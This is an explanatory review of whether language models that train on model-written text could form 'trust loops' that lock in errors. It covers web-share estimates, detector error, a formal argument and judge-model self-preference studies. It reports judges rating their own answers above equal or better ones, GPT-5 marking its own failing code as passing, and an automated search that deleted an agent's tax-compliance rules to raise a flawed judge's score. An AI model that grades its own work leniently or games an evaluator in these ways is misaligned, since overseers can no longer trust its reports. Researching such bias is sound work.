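# Self-reinforcing trust loops when models train on their own outputs

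## How model-written text gets into training data

Large language models learn to write from very large collections of existing text. Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people had written nearly all of that text. Models now learn partly from their own answers, other models' answers, and web pages that people wrote with AI. This could create a self-reinforcing trust loop, in which a model favours writing that resembles its own, trains on it, and then favours such writing more. An error in the favoured text could then persist even when better evidence was available. How serious this risk is depends partly on how much model-written text reaches a model in training and by what route.

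### How a language model learns

The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Over trillions of tokens, this produces a model that can continue almost any text. Most of the training text comes from the web, and pretraining doesn't test whether it is true. Predicting a false sentence improves the model's score just as predicting a true one does.

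*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

If the model gives each actual token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, the same as if every token were picked from four equally likely options. For any modern model, "The capital of France is Paris" has a much lower perplexity than "The capital of France is porridge." But low perplexity is a sign of familiarity, so a popular myth can score lower than an accurate sentence about something obscure.

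A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In *fine-tuning*, they repeat next-token training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from an outside check, such as a proof checker or software tests, or from another model, in which case the quality of the training depends on the quality of that model's scores.

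### Three routes

Model-written text reaches a model most directly through *self-training*. A developer has a model answer many questions, keeps some of the answers, and trains the same model or its next version on them. Reinforcement learning is similar because the model also learns from text it wrote. In *distillation*, a different model, called the teacher and usually larger or stronger, writes the answers, and a student model trains on them. This is an inexpensive way to give a small model some of the abilities of a large one.

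Model-written text can enter training data through the web without any developer deciding to include it. For example, a roofing contractor asks a chatbot for a page about leaks and publishes it. A crawler copies the page into an archive, and some months later the page is part of the raw material for a new model. The most important archive here is Common Crawl, a nonprofit collection of billions of public pages that adds a new snapshot roughly once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train the most widely used language models on filtered text from Common Crawl.

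Developers deliberately produce *synthetic data* through self-training and distillation. They know which model wrote the text and what the prompt was, and they can discard answers that fail a check. How well this filtering works depends on whether they check the answers and what they check them against. AI-written web pages are unmarked, so developers generally cannot tell which model wrote a page, whether a person corrected it, or whether it repeats many other pages from the same prompt.

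Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, expect AI-written web pages to matter for pretraining but probably not for the later stages, which mostly use newly generated data or data from training environments. But much newly generated data is also written by models, so model-written text that doesn't come from the web still enters at the stages that shape how a model answers.

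### How much of the web is AI-written?

Since nobody labels the pages, the large counts all rely on detectors, programs that infer from the wording whether a model wrote a text. Pangram, which most recent studies use, is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Binoculars divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one language model's predictions are according to another, and treats a low ratio as a sign of machine writing.

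Visokay and colleagues made the largest count, using 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran an open version of Pangram on all the pages and Binoculars on the English ones, then corrected the results for both detectors' errors. For the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports the share of these pages that the open Pangram model flagged, without correcting for the detector's errors.

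Other studies counted pages, whole sites or articles. Dolezal and colleagues sampled pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, using the first capture of each page. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used Binoculars on 15 pages per site to judge whether the whole site was mostly machine-written. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search marketing firm Graphite, averaged the results of three commercial detectors over 55,400 dated English articles.

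| Study | What it counts | Date | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Archived pages, all languages | August 2026 | about 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Archived pages, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Archived English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a date after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | mid-2025 | about 35% |
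| He and Govindan | English sites with mostly AI-written prose | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Graphite | Newly published English articles | January–March 2026 | 49.9% |

Much of the spread comes from mixing up old pages and new ones. A snapshot of the web contains a great deal of text from before 2022, which dilutes the total. Bestvater and colleagues' two figures come from the same snapshot, and the share more than triples once the undated and older pages are gone. (The 35% needs some care. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center methodology warns that these are not a random subset.)

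The same distinction helps explain an apparent contradiction. Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI-written share of all archived pages had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. If half of new articles are AI-written every year, the archive's share keeps moving towards half. But a flat share of new articles doesn't by itself explain why the archive's share would rise faster than before. The explanation may be pages that aren't articles, such as the service pages of small businesses.

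The gap between 32.8% and 10% is harder to explain, because both figures cover English pages in the same archive, a month apart, and rely on the same open detector. One difference is that Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which made up 58% of the archive across all languages, while Bestvater and colleagues describe no such cut-off. The detector, the open Pangram model, also catches only about 72% of fully AI-written English text in independent tests. If it flagged none of the pages below the cut-off and 72% of the AI-written pages above it, a true share of 32.8% among the longer pages would show up as roughly 14% of all pages.

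That calculation is crude and leaves a few percentage points unexplained. The two teams also gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main body of each page, whereas the Pew team used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which generally keep menus and footers. For training data, the count of pages with real prose seems more useful, because near-empty pages contribute almost no text.

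Counting by site gives a different result again, since one site may hold ten pages or twenty thousand. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) found that about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines were AI-generated. That figure, also quoted as about one in six, describes the search engines' citations rather than the web.

The studies also disagree about what "AI-written" means. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon, told Axios that human and AI writing are now "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy" (*AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025). Visokay and colleagues count a page as AI-written if a person wrote it and a model edited it. The study by He and Govindan tries to exclude such pages, and when models polished 328 human-written sites, its method misclassified no more than three of them in any trial. Graphite counts an article only if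 most of it looks AI-written or AI-assisted, and did not test how its detectors handle AI drafts that a person has reworked.

### What detector errors do to the counts

A detector makes two kinds of mistake, flagging human text and missing machine text. If $p$ is the true AI-written share, $s$ the fraction of AI pages that the detector catches and $e$ the fraction of human pages that it flags wrongly, then the share it flags is

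$$f = p\,s + (1-p)\,e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{f-e}{s-e}.$$

Visokay and colleagues fit a more elaborate version of this model, with separate error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated $e$ from pages archived before 2022, where almost any flag must be a mistake. On English-only pages it was 4.5%, although they had set the detector to err on 1% of human text in a test collection. With $s$ at 72%, a flagged share of 25% on these pages would mean a true share of about 30%. On pages that mix English with another language, $e$ was 28.5%. Raw counts are nearly useless for such pages, because the detector would flag more than a quarter of them even if humans had written them all.

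False alarms matter most when AI text is rare. He and Govindan give the example of a web where 5% of sites are AI-dominant. If a detector caught all of those sites but also wrongly flagged 1% of human sites, about one in six of the sites it flagged would be human. Perplexity-based detectors can make such mistakes because they measure how model-like a text is, regardless of who wrote it. He and Govindan's own method flagged a site that hosts the Bible, which appears so often in training data that its perplexity is very low.

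Using two detectors of different kinds helps identify false positives. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), one detector flagged 156 new English articles and another flagged 96, with 45 in common, but none of the older articles flagged by mistake were flagged by both. Across 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that their two detectors wrongly flagged the same page about as often as chance would predict. Two versions of Pangram are a weaker cross-check. The Pew team found that the open and commercial versions agreed on 96% of pages, but some of that agreement is expected by chance because both classify most pages as human-written. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61.

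Inexpensive detectors are missing more AI text, and these misses matter more as AI text becomes common. In September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 new sites with the commercial site builder Wix, and their Binoculars-based method caught none of them. It also missed sites they made with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models. The share of sites it flagged reached 25.0% for sites that first appeared in the first half of 2025, then dipped for those from the second half. They suspect that site owners had moved to newer models that the detector misses, so they treat their 20.9% estimate as a lower bound. Pangram's commercial version classified all 1,320 of their test pages correctly, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

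Visokay and colleagues' correction depends on benchmarks whose machine text comes from 2025 or older models, and their two detectors tend to miss the same AI pages. Both problems push the estimate down, so most of the known errors in the corrected figures would make them too low. Raw counts can be too high or too low.

### From the crawl to the training set

These percentages are not error rates. Dolezal and colleagues had people fact-check claims from their monthly samples and found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month and the share of false claims (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). This is a weak test because it compares months rather than comparing AI-written pages with human-written ones. They also found that the average score for similarity in meaning was 33% higher among AI-written or AI-assisted sites than among other sites. A thousand such pages may therefore contain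 less independent information than a thousand human-written ones.

The share of model-written text in a crawl can also differ from its share in the training data, because developers process the crawl and combine it with other sources. They remove duplicates and broken pages, apply quality filters (some of them classifiers that select web text), weight the sources, and add books, code and synthetic data. In He and Govindan's sample of 50 million archived pages, 32.0% had at least 200 tokens of English text, 27.1% also passed the rules used to screen web text for Dolma, an open training collection, and 20.7% remained after the removal of pages that mostly repeated others on the same site.

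Filtering could raise or lower the AI-written share of training data. It could raise the share because machine prose is tidy, and Dolma's rules mainly reject untidy text, such as pages full of repeated lines or fragments without punctuation. He and Govindan's 20.9% is a share of sites with at least 15 pages that had already passed those rules, so such rules let a lot of AI writing through. But Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked domains, 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones, and about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. A developer who gives extra weight to well-linked or institutional sites would therefore end up with a smaller share of AI text than the crawl contains. The published shares all describe archives, search results or samples of articles, not the final training mixture of a leading model.

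## What a trust loop is, and the argument that it could lock in errors

A *trust loop* is a cycle in which a model favours model-like text, trains on what it favoured, and as a result favours such text more. *Model-like text* has the style or content that a language model tends to produce, whoever wrote it. A person who has picked up a chatbot's phrasing can write it, and a model told to imitate a 1970s repair manual may not. *Self-authored text* is a narrower category, covering only text written by the same model that now reads, rates or retrieves it.

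Developers want a model to pick the more accurate of two texts, so "favour" here refers only to a preference between equally accurate texts. The "model" in the definition can also be a series of versions, since version 2 often trains on text that version 1 selected.

### Three senses of trust

The argument depends only on behaviour that researchers can measure, although the word "trust" suggests an attitude. Suppose the roofing contractor's AI-written page about leaks claims that a certain sealant lasts 30 years when it lasts ten.

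One kind of trust is *rating*, an explicit score or preference. A model asked to grade pages for accuracy gives the contractor's page nine out of ten and the manufacturer's correct data sheet seven. Another is *selection*, as when a search tool retrieves the contractor's page ahead of the data sheet, or a filter keeps the page for training and discards the data sheet. The last is *internalisation*, in which a model trained on the page answers related questions as if the page were true. For example, it tells a homeowner with a 12-year-old roof that the sealant has plenty of life left.

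These can occur separately. A filter may keep the page because its paragraphs are tidy, without scoring its accuracy. A model may learn the 30-year figure because it appears on 400 pages, without favouring any of them. A judge model with a strong bias changes nothing if nobody trains on its scores. An experiment that finds biased ratings therefore establishes only one link in a possible loop.

### The argument in five premises

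*Lock-in* is a state in which a belief persists although the available evidence is against it. The argument that a trust loop could lock in errors has five premises:

1. Much of the text that models train on is model-written.
2. Models favour model-like text beyond its accuracy.
3. That favour decides what the next model learns, or how strongly it learns it.
4. Training on the result increases the favour.
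5. Correction from outside is too weak to remove the errors.

*Model Autophagy Analysis to Explicate Self-consumption within Human-AI Interactions* (Yang, Ali and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of this argument. The team had six models answer questions, then score each other's answers and human answers from 1 to 5. Models tended to give high scores to their own best answers, especially ChatGPT and GPT-4. The team concluded that models would tend to select synthetic text when they filter information. But the experiments covered scoring and rewriting, and the team did not train a new model on the top-scoring answers. The models are also several generations old.

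A bias towards model-like text would have little effect if premise 1 were false and training data contained little machine-written text. The web counts suggest that there is plenty of it, at least before developers filter the data. Theorists who study model collapse, the loss of rare content and diversity when models train repeatedly on model output, often assume this premise. *Language Generation with Replay* (2026), for example, assumes that web-scale training data contains a significant amount of machine-written text.

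Without premise 2, errors in model-like text would get no more protection than anyone else's errors. The evidence on this premise mostly concerns *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output above other output, which is harmful when the other output is at least as good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) discusses several possible causes, including a model's ability to recognise its own text, its response style, and the data used in its later training. The cause matters because a bias that comes from style could extend to every model that writes similarly, whereas one that comes from self-recognition would stop at the model's own text, and a different developer's model could serve as a check.

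Premise 3 connects a model's opinions to their consequences. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated search that repeatedly edited an agent's instructions to make the agent agree with a judge. The agent correctly flagged missing tax clauses, but a corrupted label made this look like a mistake. The search therefore deleted the tax-compliance rules, and the agent's score went up as its work got worse. If someone had used the judge only once, the result would have been one wrong number. This loop changed a prompt rather than a model's training, but training against a faulty judge could go wrong in the same way. If nobody acts on a model's ratings, and its preferences affect learning in no other way, there is no loop.

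Premise 4 makes the process self-reinforcing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have begun to improve evaluators inside the same loops that the evaluators supervise. An evaluator's favour for its own style could grow in such a loop, but it may not. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a question-writer, an answerer and a judge together. During training, the judge's average accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test for such judges, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. This is evidence that a judge doesn't inevitably deteriorate in its own loop. It doesn't directly test premise 4, because a judge can become more accurate overall and still favour its own style more when the answers are equally good.

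If premise 5 were false, errors might spread for a while but would not last. An *outside check* could correct them. This is a test of truth that does not depend on the judgement of the model in training, such as a proof checker, a measurement or an independent human source. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model that a relatively small amount of high-quality real data stabilises repeated training, even when synthetic data is abundant. This is a serious objection to the lock-in argument, but data can only correct the claims it covers. Even a large supply of excellent history books would not correct an error about the sealant.

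Both the amount of outside evidence and the weight it receives matter. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) derives a threshold of mutual trust between people and an AI system. Above that threshold, the group settles on a false value even if its members keep making new measurements that are right on average, because they mistake old beliefs that come back to them for new evidence.

### A worked example

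A hypothetical pool of 100 documents contains 30 model-like ones and 70 human ones. A selector keeps 60% of the model-like documents and 40% of the human ones, so a model-like document is 1.5 times as likely to survive. This leaves 18 model-like documents and 28 human ones, raising the model-like share from 30% to 39%. The survivors are copied to restore the pool's size and go through the same selection again, with no fresh text added.

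Each round multiplies the ratio of model-like to human documents by 1.5. If $s_t$ is the model-like share after $t$ rounds, then

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{0.30}{0.70}\times 1.5^{\,t}$$

and the share goes from 30% to 39%, 49% and 59%. Now suppose that a false claim appears in 80% of model-like documents and 10% of human ones. It appears in a fraction $0.1 + 0.7s_t$ of the whole pool, which starts at 31% and passes half at the third round. The selector never looked at the claim. It only favoured the kind of document in which the claim was common.

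This is still not a trust loop. The selector that took the share from 49% to 59% was no more biased than the one that took it from 30% to 39%. A fixed factor of 1.5 is a *standing bias*, and it can do a lot of damage by repetition alone. In a trust loop, the factor itself rises because the model trained on more model-like text. Suppose it starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.02 for every percentage point that the share gains:

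| Round | Model-like share, fixed factor | False claim, fixed factor | Model-like share, rising factor | False claim, rising factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 31% | 30% | 31% |
| 1 | 39% | 37% | 39% | 37% |
| 2 | 49% | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| 3 | 59% | 51% | 68% | 57% |

A standing bias and a trust loop look much alike for the first few rounds, so a growing share of model-like text is poor evidence of a trust loop. A better test would be to give every version of the model the same fixed pool and measure the factor by which it favours model-like documents. That factor would stay at 1.5 for every version under a standing bias, but would rise in a trust loop.

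The long-run difference is easier to see in theory. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when people repeatedly choose their favourite outputs and a model trains on the choices. If people choose among very many candidates, the probability $p_t(x)$ of an output $x$ changes each round by

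$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}\!\left[e^{r(y)}\right]}$$

where $r(x)$ is a fixed score for how much people like it. Setting $e^{r}$ to 1.5 for model-like documents and 1 for the rest gives the fixed-factor example. Ferbach and colleagues proved that, without fresh data, the model's output converges on whatever has the highest score among the things it could produce at the start.

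Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, also let preferences change. In their model, users' tastes drift towards the average of what the system produces. An output with a large enough head start can then take over, even if another would have won from a different starting point. They call this "winner lock-in". When they mixed in enough fixed reference data each round, the system reached the same end state wherever it began. The drifting tastes are those of human users, so the result shows what such a loop can do, but not whether a model's own preferences drift in this way.

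Fresh text has a similar effect in the document example. Suppose that after each selection, fresh text that is 30% model-like replaces half the pool. With the factor fixed at 1.5, the model-like share settles at 40%, because selection raises it to 50% and the fresh text brings it back to 40%. With the rising factor from the table, the share settles at about 44%. The initial share doesn't affect either result, so a trust loop can exist without locking anything in.

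Lock-in needs a steeper response. Suppose the factor is 1.5 when model-like text makes up less than half of the pool and 6 when it makes up more. A pool that starts at 30% still settles at 40%. But if a temporary flood of AI text pushes the share to 55%, the share climbs to 60% and stays there after the flood ends. The false claim then appears in 52% of documents rather than 38%, although the fresh text is the same in both cases. The sudden jump is artificial, but a smooth rise would also create two end points if it were steep enough. Premises 4 and 5 therefore depend on how fast favour grows compared with the supply of fresh text.

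### Hard cases

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. In that case, an outside check, such as maths problems with known solutions, would show that its high ratings are deserved. If training then improves its answers, its preference for them may rise further without any trust loop. The definition therefore compares texts of equal accuracy. This makes trust loops difficult to detect in subjects like history or medical advice, where the independent answers needed to judge accuracy may be hard to get.

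Repeated copying can change a pool of text even when nothing favours one piece of text over another. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates *drift*, the random effect of repeated copying, from selection. Under drift, a rare word keeps the same share on average, but a finite sample can miss it. If the word makes up a fraction $p$ of the text and the new batch contains $M$ words, the chance that the batch lacks it is $(1-p)^M$. A word that appears once in 100,000 words has about a 30% chance of being absent from a batch of 120,000, and if that batch replaces the whole collection, the word is lost. Drift can remove an obscure truth or an obscure error, but neither case is a trust loop.

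Selection can also help. In Riis's model, selecting for correctness, quality or novelty can preserve structure that would disappear if people published what the models generated without filtering it.

Pages can also become less diverse without misleading readers, for example if every roofing page ends up with the same five headings and the same correct advice. The loss of variety could still matter later, because the unusual pages that disappeared may have included the one with a correction.

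A trust loop can entrench a true belief in the same way as a false one. Suppose a loop keeps strengthening the true claim that a sealant lasts ten years. This is not lock-in, because the evidence agrees with the belief. Then the manufacturer changes the formula, and the sealant lasts twenty years. If models keep answering "ten" despite the new data sheets, the belief is locked in, even though the loop itself has not changed. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" more broadly, for any idea or value that becomes dominant and persistent, including where there may be no objective truth.

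### The gauge that checks itself

Confirming a source's reliability by consulting the same source is a mistake that philosophers call *bootstrapping*. The standard example comes from Jonathan Vogel, who in 2000 described a driver called Roxanne. She believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, though she has never checked whether it works. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning. The gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She then infers that the gauge was right this time. After many days of this, she concludes from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable, even though a broken gauge would have produced the same record.

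Vogel used the example to challenge *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge in the story happens to work, so reliabilism seems to justify each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank, and with them her conclusion that the gauge is reliable. Rejecting her final generalisation doesn't solve the problem. Titelbaum points out that if Roxanne already knew the gauge was either always right or always wrong, one reading would be enough for her to "prove" that it was always right.

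In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects every theory that lets a source justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think it reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, James van Cleve argued that the obvious response, demanding those reasons first, seems to lead to wide-ranging scepticism. Any reasons for trusting eyesight would have to come from some source, and we would then need reasons to trust that source too.

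Many replies therefore look for a narrower rule. Titelbaum proposes that a good theory should not allow a "no-lose investigation", one that a person knows in advance could support a claim but could never count against it. His example is a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is, and to invent convincing ones if he isn't. The stories should not persuade the king either way, even if they are true.

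Jonathan Weisberg objects to how Roxanne gets from her premises to her conclusion. She infers fuel levels from the gauge readings, then uses those levels as evidence that the gauge is reliable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, this is *epistemic feedback*, meaning that the conclusion is more probable given her intermediate beliefs than given her original premises. Weisberg's abstract, in PhilArchive's *Results for 'bootstrapping'*, compares the error to generalising from a small or biased sample. He also argues that bootstrapping remains possible even if a person must know that a source is reliable before learning from it. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, object that Weisberg's blanket ban on such reasoning is too strong and that fairly modest restrictions are enough.

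A model grading itself resembles Roxanne when the same mistake affects both the answer and the grade. If a model has wrongly learned that the sealant lasts 30 years, it will probably write "30 years" and then mark that answer as correct. Even if it agrees with itself a hundred times, that isn't evidence of how long the sealant lasts. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that self-verification cannot detect errors a model makes consistently.

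Using a second model doesn't necessarily help. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes an agent that calls a "risk expert" tool, which is just another language model. The software records the tool's reply, "high risk", as it would a database result, so it treats a guess as a new observation. The paper is an argument about software design and includes no experiment. It seems too strict in always treating a model's output as weak evidence. If people have tested a judge model against known answers, its verdicts on similar questions carry some weight.

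The comparison with Roxanne also fails because her check can never disagree with the gauge, while a model can write an answer and then reject it. Checking may be a different and easier task than answering. For example, it is hard to find the factors of a large number but easy to multiply them together. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, treats self-assessment as a separate, fallible process that may use different information from the process that reached the conclusion. If it does, each process can catch some of the other's mistakes, so a self-check is not automatically a no-lose investigation.

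Training can destroy that advantage. Training a model on its own verdicts changes the model, whereas Roxanne's habit doesn't change how accurate her gauge is. Agolli argues that rewarding a system whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree could improve its reasoning, or could just teach it to approve whatever it concludes. Agreement would rise in both cases, so telling them apart would require an outside check.

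## Do models rate text like their own too highly?

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers because it is much faster than a person. Most of the evidence on premise 2, that models favour model-like text more than its accuracy justifies, comes from experiments with these *judge models*. Nobody in these experiments trained a new model on the top-rated text, so the results can show whether a bias exists but not whether it grows.

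### Measuring self-preference

A developer can ask a judge model to choose between two answers, score a single answer (from 1 to 5, for example), rank a list, or decide whether an answer meets each item on a checklist. Choices between two answers depend heavily on their order. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that when the two texts swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 89% of the time. Researchers therefore usually ask twice, once in each order, and average the results.

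A judge may often pick its own answer because it writes good answers, so its win rate alone doesn't measure self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model, did so for only 18.8%. The judges as a group also put Opus first and Qwen last, so the gap may at least partly reflect the quality of the answers.

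Differences in answer quality can badly distort measures of self-preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied judges from four model families (each a line of related models from one developer). They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The result closely tracked the quality of the families' answers (correlation 0.95), so it was a very poor measure of bias.

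A better measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. For a given question, let $r_{kj}$ be the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, with 1 the best. With $J$ judges, Ansari and colleagues define the bias of model $j$ as

$$D_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kj} \;-\; r_{jj}$$

which is the average rank from the other judges minus the rank from the model itself. All eight models had a positive score, and the average was 1.22 places. The largest, 2.94 places, belonged to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its win rate implies that it put its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges put the same answers at about 4.7. Even Qwen 3.8 27B, which nearly always ranked itself near the bottom, placed its answers 0.32 places higher than the others did.

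This measure can understate bias at the top of the list. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its score of 0.97 was close to the maximum possible, about 1.0.

A bigger worry is that the other judges might be wrong. Until doctors finish reviewing the answers, a model would look biased if it alone gave its own answer credit for the right dose. But whatever the correct order is, the models overrated their own answers by about one place on average. The places from first to eighth average 4.5, and the models ranked their own answers at about 3.4 on average.

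### The finding from 2024

The idea that models favour their own writing because they recognise it comes largely from Panickssery and colleagues. They had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise news articles, 1,000 from each of two collections. They asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly when a person had written the alternative.

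The team detected a bias between models without using human quality scores. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance in the same comparison. The two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 130%, so at least one model is favouring itself. The real figures for each pair of models also added up to more than 100%.

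Next, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. Models that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more, and the relationship was close to linear. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line. This supports a link between recognition and preference, but fine-tuning could also change something else that affects both. For example, fine-tuning for recognition also made the models' choices more confident. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

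### A control for hard questions

A judge may pick its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard. A model that got a maths problem wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, and a judge that guesses between two answers will pick its own about half the time. Earlier studies counted those picks as self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated guessing from favouritism by changing the author. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer from another model, and recorded the probability $v_{\text{own}}$ that the judge voted for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with an inferior one from a third model, and recorded the probability $v_{\text{sub}}$ that the judge voted for the substitute. The self-preference on each question is the difference:

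$$\text{self-preference} = v_{\text{own}} - v_{\text{sub}}$$

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama 3.1 70B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 46.8%, compared with 39.5% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 7.3-point difference counts as self-preference.

The team applied this control to repeats of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, only 10.4% of the measured bias remained. In 44% of the experiments, the judges showed no self-preference or preferred text that wasn't their own.

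| Judge | Task | Support for its own inferior answer | Difference from another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | MMLU | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MMLU | 60.0% | +12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Maths problems | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

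The GPT-4 rows come from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 supported its own inferior summaries less than those of other models. This undermines the original claim that GPT-4 unfairly favours its own summaries. It isn't strong evidence that GPT-4 judges its own summaries too harshly, because the two rows rest on 59 and 104 cases, and GPT-5 rather than a person decided which summaries were inferior.

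The remaining bias also varied with model size, which the 10.4% average doesn't show. On MMLU, it rose with every step up in size in the Qwen2.5 family, and the Llama models showed a similar pattern. The samples are small for the strongest models because they get few questions wrong. Still, the trend gives no reason to expect larger models to judge their own work more fairly.

Other results vary a lot from one judge to another. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviews several of them, including a test by Yang, Hu and colleagues in which 20 judges compared pairs of equally good answers. Eight judges favoured their own answers and nine did the opposite.

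The control by Roytburg and colleagues has an important limit for studying trust loops, because the substitute answer also comes from a model. If a judge favours all model-like text, it will favour the substitute too, and the subtraction will remove that preference. The result is therefore evidence against a large preference specifically for the judge's own text, but it doesn't show whether judges favour model-like text in general.

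Guessing also can't explain the largest biases that Ansari and colleagues found. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol put its own at 1.7. Guessing could explain the result for Qwen 3.8 27B, because the other judges put its answers at about 7.0, and any randomness in Qwen's own rankings would tend to move its answers up.

### Better, familiar or recognised?

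A judge might rate its own text highly for three main reasons, which differ in how much other text would also get higher ratings.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Text that would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The text is better | An outside check agrees with the judge | Good text, whoever wrote it |
| The text is familiar | Ratings rise as perplexity falls, whoever wrote the text | All model-like text, especially from related models |
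| The judge recognises its own text | Ratings depend on who the judge takes the author to be | Self-authored text, and text that the judge mistakes for its own |

Quality explains much of why models rate their own text highly. Żatuchin cites Chen, Wei and colleagues, who found that strong judges mostly deserved the high ratings they gave themselves on tasks with checkable answers. But outside checks also show that judges can be too generous. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used requirements that a program can verify, such as "no commas" or a test that a piece of code must pass. They counted how often each judge marked a requirement as met when the answer had failed it.

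On coding problems, GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own code as with code from unrelated models. However, its verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, and its bugs may be harder to spot than those of weaker models. When checking requirements such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges favoured their own answers, but only two did so clearly enough to rule out chance.

The main evidence for familiarity comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used a collection of 33,000 chatbot conversations in which people had already compared two models' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. (Some of that gap may be the effect of hard cases that Roytburg and colleagues later described.)

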